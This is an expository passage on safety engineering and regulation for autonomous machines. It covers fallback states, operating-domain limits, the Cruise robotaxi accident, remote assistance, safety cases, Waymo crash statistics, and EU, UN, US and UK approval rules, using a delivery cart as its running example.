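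Unlike a fixed assessment, a risk estimate made at runtime can account for a new school on the cart's route without anyone revising the cart's settings. If the designers included the number of children nearby as a condition, the cart will slow down on the first morning of term. If they included only the total number of pedestrians, it may slow down a little for the crowd at the gate but pass a single late child at full speed.

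## Stopping, falling back and handing over to people

Most of the barriers described so far end by stopping the machine. This works for most factory arms, but on a street the cart may stop in front of a bus.

### Where stopping is dangerous

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create risks. For example, a robot arm that freezes while tipping a ladle of molten metal keeps pouring. In a factory, the arm repeats a known program, so engineers can go through it and find such moments, but outdoors the danger of stopping depends on where the machine is.

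- A car stops in a motorway lane. A driver approaching at 65 mph (29 m/s) who takes 2.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 133 m. If the stopped car is 80 m beyond a bend, the driver will hit it at about 27 m/s.
- A car stops on a rail crossing. A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 550 m, so the car has to get off the rails even with a fault that would justify stopping anywhere else.
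- A drone cuts its motors at a height of 100 m. It reaches the ground after about 4.5 s, at up to 44 m/s if air resistance is ignored. Hovering is the closest it can come to standstill, and that lasts only as long as the battery.
- A ship stops its engine 500 m from rocks in a current of 1 m/s. It has a little over eight minutes, and an anchor helps only if the water is shallow enough.

Unlike most factory arms, a drone or a ship needs power, steering and an estimate of its position to reach a safe state, so the functions that bring it to that state need their own integrity level.

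### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot has the same problem indoors, because it needs its motors to stay upright. If a uniform pole 1.7 m tall tips over, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s, nearly five times the cart's top speed. This is only a rough guide to how fast a robot would fall, but anyone within 1.7 m of a robot that height is clearly in danger if it loses power, including whoever has just pressed the emergency stop.

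An emergency stop normally either cuts the power at once or brings the machine to a controlled stop first. Only the controlled stop is very useful for a two-legged robot, which has to sit or lie down before the power is cut. The balancing software and leg motors must keep working until then, so they become part of the safety function.

No published ISO standard covers these robots in factories. According to the proposal for one, which BSI hosts, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the standard for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 to cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In mid-2026 the standard was a committee draft, an early stage at which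 national bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a two-legged robot carrying parcels down the cart's street. China may regulate such robots more broadly. 周 and 张 (2026) write in the Xinhua news report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the industry ministry is seeking comments on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including their mechanical and electrical safety. The requirements themselves have not yet been set.

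### From a fault to a minimal risk condition

Designers of road vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its task safely. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the standard that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that this risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

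A vehicle gets there in four steps:

1. It detects a fault, or detects that it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). A monitor that switches to a backup controller is one way of starting the sequence.
2. It chooses a manoeuvre from a ranked list.
3. It carries out the manoeuvre and comes to rest.
4. Someone repairs it, restarts it or takes it away.

Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, gave California's regulators two investigation reports that include its own ranked list:

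| State | What the car can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Everything, since the fault is harmless | Finish the shift |
| DS2 | Everything, if necessary within stricter limits | Finish the trip and return to the depot |
| DS3 | Drive, but with degraded performance | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Drive on its secondary system | Slow down gradually while steering clear of high-risk areas such as intersections |
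| DS5 | Stop, with no primary automated driving left | Stop quickly in its lane |

The list ranks the car's remaining abilities but takes little account of where the car is. In state DS5, the car would stop in its lane even if the lane crossed a railway. Designers have to prevent this, for instance by letting the car enter a crossing only when the far side is clear and the car could still get across after any single failure. Ships that hold their position with thrusters already run a similar calculation.

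The cart needs such a rule for the road it crosses. Suppose the road is 7 m wide and the camera fails when the cart has covered 5 m. If the scanner still works, the cart can creep the last 2 m at 0.5 m/s and reach the kerb in 4 s. If it stopped at once, it would stand in traffic until a worker arrived, perhaps 20 minutes later. Creeping on is almost certainly safer here, but the designers have to decide this in advance and keep the protective stop active in case someone is standing at the kerb.

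Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing such plans by withdrawing the machine's permission to act at random moments and comparing its behavior with the approved plan. This tests ordinary situations well, but only about two of 200 random interruptions on the cart's 600 m route would fall on the 7 m crossing, so the testers should deliberately add some there.

### Stage 7 of the SACE guidance

In stage 7 of their guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to show that a machine remains sufficiently safe outside the conditions they designed it for. This means showing that the machine detects when it is leaving those conditions, has a strategy that keeps it safe outside them, and stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

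Perfect recognition is impossible, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend margins and substitute measurements. If a drone may fly in wind of up to 15 km/h, its software might use a limit of 12 km/h. A car without a rain gauge might treat the fastest wiper setting as the limit, provided that the wipers reach it before the rain reaches the real limit. Developers then consider four situations: approaching the boundary and crossing it, each from the inside and from the outside. In each, the machine might recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it, report one that is not there, or keep its conclusion too briefly or too long. If the cart kept its conclusion too briefly, it would keep stopping and setting off again when the rain hovered around its limit of 2 mm an hour, so it needs a minimum waiting time.

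For the crossing itself, developers draw a model with four states. The cart's might look like this:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | Normal delivery | The cart drives on in heavy rain |
| Not operating autonomously | The cart waits at the depot | The cart stands in the rain until a worker comes |

There are 12 possible transitions between these states. Hawkins and colleagues say that the two in which a machine starts to operate autonomously outside its domain should never happen. They expect it to be safe for a machine that is already outside to stop operating autonomously. That is plausible if a driver takes over, but a driverless cart would stop wherever it was. Its designers would have to divide the bottom right-hand state into at least two, because a cart is safer parked against a wall than stopped on a crossing.

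The strategy for operation outside the domain depends on what the machine can change. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the weather and needs another plan. Satellites that lose contact with the ground fall back on a few basic behaviours, such as turning their solar panels to the sun and listening for commands. Hawkins and colleagues also want developers to document why they accept the remaining risk, because it often falls on people other than the engineers who accept it.

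### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. These are the main events from the investigation reports and Koopman's analysis of them, with times measured from the Cruise car's impact:

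| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
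| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car moved the second time because its software had misclassified the collision. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors had only her raised leg in view. The collision software placed her beside the car and classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to respond to a side collision by moving to the outermost lane and stopping there, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.

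The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position. If either the map or the classification had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. A side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body made one wheel turn differently from the others. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

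It is disputed whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it could have if it had commanded the brakes no later than 0.78 s before the impact, which is when she landed in its lane. Yet Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, about two seconds earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile, and Koopman's argument that stopping in time was physically possible is more convincing.

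There is much less dispute about the pull-over. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. It found no hardware or software fault that contributed, and the car did what its designers had specified for a side collision. A better check of its ODD would not have helped, because the car was on an ordinary city street.

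Pulling over is a sensible response to a scraped door because it clears the lane. But the designers mistakenly let the car move again before it had established where the person was. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged quick pull-overs. He recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, and stay still until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone under the car. The Cruise car waited for a twentieth of a second. Its remote staff were connected within five seconds, so a ten-second wait might have given them a chance to intervene.

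In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo (2026) reports that its own fleet drives over four million miles a week. At that mileage, a fleet with the same defect could have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

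Another vehicle may hit a stationary car, or the car may block an ambulance. After a collision with a person, these risks are usually smaller than the risks of moving the car. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) warns that further movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

### People as the last barrier

When a machine has no safe manoeuvre left, designers often plan to hand control to a person. People who are already driving can react quickly. Exponent cites research in which their average response time was 1.1 to 1.6 s for a hazard they expected, and about 2 to 3 s for an unexpected one at night. Taking over from an automated system is much slower, because the driver first has to work out what is going on. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 s to stabilise the car's steering, during which a car at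 65 mph travels about a kilometre.

Warning the driver earlier helps only if the system can detect the problem 35 s ahead. It may be able to do this for the end of a motorway, but not for a person who falls into the lane. Asking the driver to watch the road continuously doesn't solve the problem either, because people are poor at monitoring a system when they rarely have to intervene, as the Tempe crash showed. They also lose practice, and then have to take over in the most difficult situations. Hawkins and colleagues add that a supervisor who does not understand what a machine is doing may override a safe action and make things worse.

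Robotaxi companies have mostly given people a smaller task. Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car, such as which way to go around an obstacle, but do not drive it. Some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, as of February, they had never done so outside training.

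Connection delays matter little for this kind of help. The Verge quotes Waymo's figures of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. At 2 mph, a car moves 13 cm in 150 milliseconds. If someone had to steer it at 65 mph, it would travel more than 4 m before a command based on the latest image could reach it.

The number of staff is a greater limitation. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in the Philippines, and that no other US operator uses staff abroad. The ratio is reasonable as long as cars rarely need help and don't need it at the same time.

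In early 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked seven US operators about their remote staff. His office found that delays varied between companies, apparently because each decides for itself what delay is safe. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Markey's office doubts this because of an NTSB investigation into an incident with a Waymo car. If the office is right, the software that should catch a remote assistant's mistake can miss it.

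After the Cruise accident, a bystander called the emergency services. The remote staff had seen and heard the collision, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called. Companies can fix this fairly easily by requiring staff to call for help whenever they suspect an injury.

### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that they caused a backlog, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the fleet to pull over and park.

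Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Together, the assistants can handle 2,400 requests an hour.

| Situation | Requests per moving car per hour | Time per request | Cars standing at any time | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1 | 30 s | About 8 | 30 s |
| Blackout | 3 | 30 s | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Blackout with gridlock | 3 | 60 s | 600 | 30 minutes |

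In the blackout, cars keep joining those already waiting until only 800 are still moving, and these send no more than 2,400 requests an hour. Gridlock could well double the time per request, which would leave only 400 cars moving. Stanford CIS describes robotaxis that blocked one another during the blackout, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if each assistant deals with one car at a time.

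The blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that has lost its connection cannot get remote help, however many assistants are on duty. Remote assistance was not an independent barrier, because the same power failure created the need for help, overloaded the assistants and threatened their connection to the cars.

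Fortune (2025) reports Koopman's view that the problem was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, because Waymo could not handle so many requests at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check at some intersections, so the software has to be right more often.

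The cart company could instead limit the number of carts on the street to what its staff can clear away. If 200 carts stop at once and ten workers need 20 minutes for each, the last cart will block the pavement for almost seven hours. To clear them all within an hour, the company could run no more than 30 at a time.

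## Proving and approving safety

Suppose the cart's designers have surveyed the street, written operating limits, fitted a certified scanner, added a runtime barrier and hired workers to clear stranded carts. Each measure has its own test results, but the council wants one answer on whether the cart may use the pavement. The designers can combine the results in a safety case.

### A safety case for the cart

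A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Engineers now write safety cases for railways, aircraft, medical devices and cars, often as a tree in which claims are broken into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

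The cart's top claim might be "The cart is adequately safe when it delivers parcels on the pavements of four named streets within its operating limits". The designers have to define each term. "The cart" means one design with one version of the software, and "adequately safe" could mean fewer than one serious injury per 10 million km. They then divide the claim into smaller ones:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible objection |
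|---|---|---|---|
| The cart stops before it reaches anyone the scanner detects | Its protective zone is longer than its stopping distance on every permitted surface | Brake tests with a full load on dry, wet and sloping pavement | The wind may bring down wet leaves after the morning check |
| The scanner reliably detects anyone in the cart's path | Everyone on the designers' list reflects enough of the beam at shin height | The scanner's certificate, and tests with a child-sized dummy and a wheelchair | The certificate supports only performance level d |
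| The cart stays within its operating limits | A clock, a map, a rain gauge, the scanner, the council's list of roadworks and a daily walk cover every limit | Records of 500 trial deliveries | The council's list omits emergency repairs |
| The cart does not stop on a crossing | After any single fault, it can still creep to the kerb | Tests with deliberate faults on a closed crossing | A flat battery stops the motors as well |

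The arguments matter because test results do not support a claim by themselves. If the cart stops in time on 300 patches of wet pavement, someone still has to explain why those patches resemble the ones on the route. Hawkins builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called such an explanation a warrant and wanted arguments to include their exceptions.

The objection about the certificate invalidates this safety case, because the protective stop needs level e on the street. Someone who read the scanner's certificate without the risk graph would not notice the problem. The designers could add a second, independent way of detecting people. They could also slow the cart until a collision would cause only slight injuries, which would lower the required level to c.

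Hawkins recommends separating the main argument about hazards from the reasons for trusting the evidence and from the operator's duties. For the cart, the brake tests would go in the main argument, the measuring instruments' calibration records in an attached argument, and the worker's morning walk in a section for the operator. Combining all three makes the document so long that readers can hardly tell which measures protect people.

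### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that it contains criteria for deciding whether a safety case is acceptable. According to Koopman and Widen, it also has extensive lists of prompts that encourage people writing a safety case to consider unusual conditions in the ODD. An assessor can check whether the case deals with each prompt.

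UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, whereas machine designers usually judge each hazard separately. Suppose the cart has 50 known hazards, each injuring someone once every 10,000 years. The company might accept any one of them, but together they injure someone once every 200 years per cart, or five times a year in a fleet of 1,000.

The standard lets the company decide what "safe" means, because a vehicle counts as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the company's own safety case. This flexibility is useful for new kinds of vehicle, but people who live on the cart's street might want a stricter limit than the company does. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that UL 4600 and related standards remain difficult to apply consistently to complex systems built from data.

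### Do authors only look for good news?

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as Hawkins recounts, and concluded that a carefully prepared one would have prevented the loss.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, criticises the safety case approach itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and other papers. As Hawkins summarises them, her main objections are that safety case writers look for evidence that confirms safety, often write the case after the design is finished, and treat it as paperwork. The cart's designers might, for example, record 500 successful deliveries and never ask why a worker twice had to pull the cart out of a bus shelter.

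Leveson would rather have developers follow a required process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that such a process is not subject to confirmation bias, because developers do not select what to tell the regulator. This is convincing for a required brake test, whose result they must report either way, but less so for a hazard analysis. Without breaking any rule, a team that uses STPA can fail to think of jaywalkers, and a team that uses the risk graph can be too optimistic about whether pedestrians can step aside.

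*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that Leveson's 2011 paper gives too much weight to the Nimrod and too little to researchers who have described the benefits of safety cases. Wilkinson accepts that rigorous evidence is lacking, since it is difficult to prove that a safety case prevented an accident. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end, but they find the worry about confirmation bias credible. Chris Hobbs also finds it credible in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), which reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

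The most practical response is to have someone look for reasons why the case could be wrong. Engineers call these defeaters, and the objections in the cart's table are examples. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes recording the search for defeaters as carefully as engineers record hazards. It also proposes a countercase, in which a team argues that the system is not safe. For the cart, that team might start with the glass bus shelter. Hawkins likewise wants authors to challenge each level of the argument before adding the next, with an independent review to follow.

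A countercase should help, but it does not remove the problem of bias. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that finding defeaters takes a lot of work and depends on the judgement of analysts, who may be biased too. A countercase is probably most useful when its authors do not work for the company and gain nothing if the cart goes into service.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

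A safety case can include accident statistics if the system has travelled far enough. Suppose human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which was roughly the US average in 2013. If a driverless fleet had the same rate λ, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be

P = e^(−λ × n)

This probability falls to 5% when

n = ln(20) / λ = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

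After 275 million miles without a death, the company can claim with 95% confidence that its fleet has a lower fatality rate than the benchmark. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

The fleet must drive much farther to prove it is safer than people if the difference is small. If its true death rate is 20% lower, the company would typically need about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43, just enough of a difference to rule out chance at the same level of confidence.

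The cart company has the same problem on a smaller scale. To show that its carts cause fewer than one serious injury per 10 million km, it needs them to drive about 30 million km without a serious injury. A fleet of 1,000 carts that each cover 20 km a day would take about four years. The company cannot gather this evidence before approval. The calculation also holds only if the software, the streets and the people on them stay much the same over that time.

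### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes a comparison between their crashes and those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The counts below follow from its figures:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | −82% |
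| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | −95% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage data from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense areas usually have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of these to the police.

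Without the last correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. But Waymo does not apply a similar correction to serious injuries, and the reduction there is even larger, so the general finding that its taxis injure fewer people per mile does not depend on the correction.

The percentage reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's taxis have similar injury crash rates in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86). The human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because it lacks suitable data on when people drive.

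Another objection is that many human drivers have old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that addressed this using data from 25 million driverless miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. However, Waymo took part in the study, which covers a tenth of the current mileage.

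More independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the institute's researchers judged for themselves which of 736 crashes with automated vehicles were serious enough to report to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.3 per million miles. This supports Waymo's general conclusion. However, the crash reports still come from the companies, and Waymo lists the institute's chief research officer among its safety research partners.

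The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo gives no separate figure for them because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically meaningful result. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes it has classified as serious can have been fatal. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That benchmark is also a poor match for taxis on city streets. Still, a death rate above that of human drivers seems unlikely, because the few serious crashes would have to be unusually deadly.

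### What an average can hide

A low average injury rate shows that the taxis prevent many injuries overall, but it is little evidence about any particular hazard. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it does not cover the taxis' entries into closed freeway lanes. Those entries would not have changed the figures anyway, because nobody reported a collision, but a road worker who has just seen a taxi drive between the cones still has good reason to worry about the next one.

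An average can also hide a danger to a small group. Suppose blind people account for 1% of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers, or about one. If the taxis were twice as dangerous to blind people as human drivers are, the expected number of such crashes would be about two, and there would be a 16% chance of none. The taxis' total for all pedestrians would still be more than 90% lower than the total expected from human drivers.

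Rare software defects are equally hard to find this way. If Waymo's taxis had a defect like the one behind the Cruise accident, and it seriously injured someone every 100 million miles, it would add about three crashes to their total. The reduction in serious crashes would be about 90% instead of 95%, which is still excellent. But the company would have to find and correct the defect, and it would learn more from investigating a single crash than from the average.

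Waymo's crash statistics are also hard to apply to a new software version, because they pool results from many versions, and one released last month has contributed only a small share of the 271.3 million miles. Waymo therefore uses its safety case and tests to decide whether a new version is ready, and the crash statistics to check afterwards whether that process works.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

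The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes approved road vehicles, most aircraft and seagoing ships. The cart would probably fall under it, because its top speed of 5.4 km/h is too low for EU vehicle approval. National or local authorities decide separately whether the cart may use the pavement.

Several requirements are directly relevant to autonomous machines:

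| Requirement | Effect on the cart |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer sets the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment | The designers decide how large the protective zone must be at each speed |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if this could create danger | The cart may learn to slow down near a school, but not to shrink its zone after a month without accidents |
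| A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | The cart may not discover a short cut through a car park and start using it |
| Autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both | The hall allows either solution, but the street leaves only detection |
| A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position | Staff can move the cart off a crossing, but cannot drive it to the customer |
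| An outside body must assess safety functions with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning | A camera model that triggers the protective stop and keeps learning needs this assessment |

These requirements keep the law centred on fixed risk assessment. Dynamic risk assessment is still possible as long as the machine stays within limits the manufacturer has already assessed.

Under the Regulation, the European Commission can require outside assessment for a category of machinery that presents a serious risk if, for example, harmonised standards are missing or the methods of risk assessment for a new technology are uncertain. Both reasons apply to learned perception. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that a company trains once and then freezes. Such a model can fail to detect the same people as one that continues to learn, so excluding it would leave much of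 the risk to the manufacturer's own judgement.

By 29 May 2026, the EU had amended the Regulation once, to add rules for goods needed in a crisis. This amendment did not change the requirements above.

### Approval of road vehicles and ships

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the supporters included the European Union, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

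The rules consist of two similar texts. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one is a binding regulation for countries, such as EU members and Japan, that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, which decide for themselves whether to put it into national law.

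UN Regulation No. 185, the binding text of the rules, cannot come into force before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Its evidence is a safety case and an audited safety management system, which covers how the company develops and operates its vehicles. According to a UN meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on this evidence and on monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. This suits vehicles that face more hazards than any list of tests can cover. It also makes approval depend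 on how well each authority can judge a safety case, and a country that recognises another country's approval relies on that country's judgement.

Waymo's statistics would help with such a case but not settle it, because they compare the taxis with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, while the UN standard refers to a careful driver. The crash rate of careful drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has reliable figures for how many miles they drive. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as final proof of the technology.

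In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that the federal standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems and that each state decides about testing and operation. The same software can therefore need permission in one state and not in another. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN template, but a vote for the template does not by itself create a US safety standard.

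A paper NHTSA submitted to the UN group in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists possible chapters on work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Cruise's accident and Waymo's recalls show why a general comparison with human drivers is not enough for these topics.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. Each authorised vehicle has one company responsible for how it drives. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents. As of 2025, the government planned to start running the whole system in the second half of 2027.

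Rules for autonomous ships are less advanced. In 2025, the International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, learn from its use, and bring a mandatory code into force in January 2032. The voluntary code sets goals instead of prescribing detailed designs, and calls for a description of the conditions in which the ship may operate and of its fallback responses. Every ship still needs a human master, who may be on shore. This gradual approach seems reasonable because few such ships exist, but for several years shipowners and national authorities will have much freedom in judging safety.

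Experts who reviewed the UN vehicle regulations concluded that delivery robots might need a separate vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Without one, a company that wants to use the same cart in several countries will probably have to seek approval from each one separately. The EU already has a more uniform system for drone operators.

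### Software updates and evidence from operation

A safety case applies to one version of the software, but developers may release a new version every few weeks. Regulators deal with this in different ways:

| Rules | Software updates | Evidence from operation |
|---|---|---|
| EU machinery | An unplanned change that creates or increases a risk and requires certain new protective measures is a "substantial modification". Whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's duties | Manufacturers must correct, withdraw or recall unsafe machines and immediately inform the authorities of a risk |
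| UN road vehicles | Manufacturers manage updates under audited procedures and check whether an update affects the approval | Vehicles record safety data, and manufacturers monitor performance and report serious events |
| US road vehicles | Manufacturers certify their own changes | NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls |
| UK road vehicles | The responsible company must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the conditions of its authorisation | The government monitors performance, and inspectors investigate incidents |
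| Ships | The flag state decides whether a change needs a new survey or approval | Shipowners' experience with the voluntary code is meant to inform the mandatory one |

The EU definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A dealer who doubles the cart's top speed and has to fit a longer-range scanner and change the safety controls has probably made a substantial modification. A monthly update that the manufacturer planned from the start is not one, even if it contains a serious mistake. The manufacturer is still responsible for the machine's safety. Authorities can request the source code if they need it to check compliance, but they may have no reason to ask until something goes wrong.

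The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report serious events, which gives authorities a better chance of noticing a bad update early. In September 2026, a UN working group was still discussing how to include software identification and update provisions in several vehicle regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Investigators need to know which software version a vehicle was running to tell whether an update caused a crash.

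Common problems show up in operating data sooner than rare ones. At four million miles a week, Waymo's taxis have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, the company could probably notice within about a month. But driving 275 million miles would take roughly 69 weeks, and the company would replace the software many times in that period. Developers therefore have to judge an update's effect on rare fatal crashes mainly from simulations, tests and analysis of what they changed.

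The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. If a school opens on the cart's route, the EU rules on substantial modifications do not apply, because the manufacturer has not modified the cart. In the operator's part of the safety case, the company can require someone to review the route every month and after any notice of new building work. That person also needs the authority to stop deliveries on the street until the designers have reassessed it.
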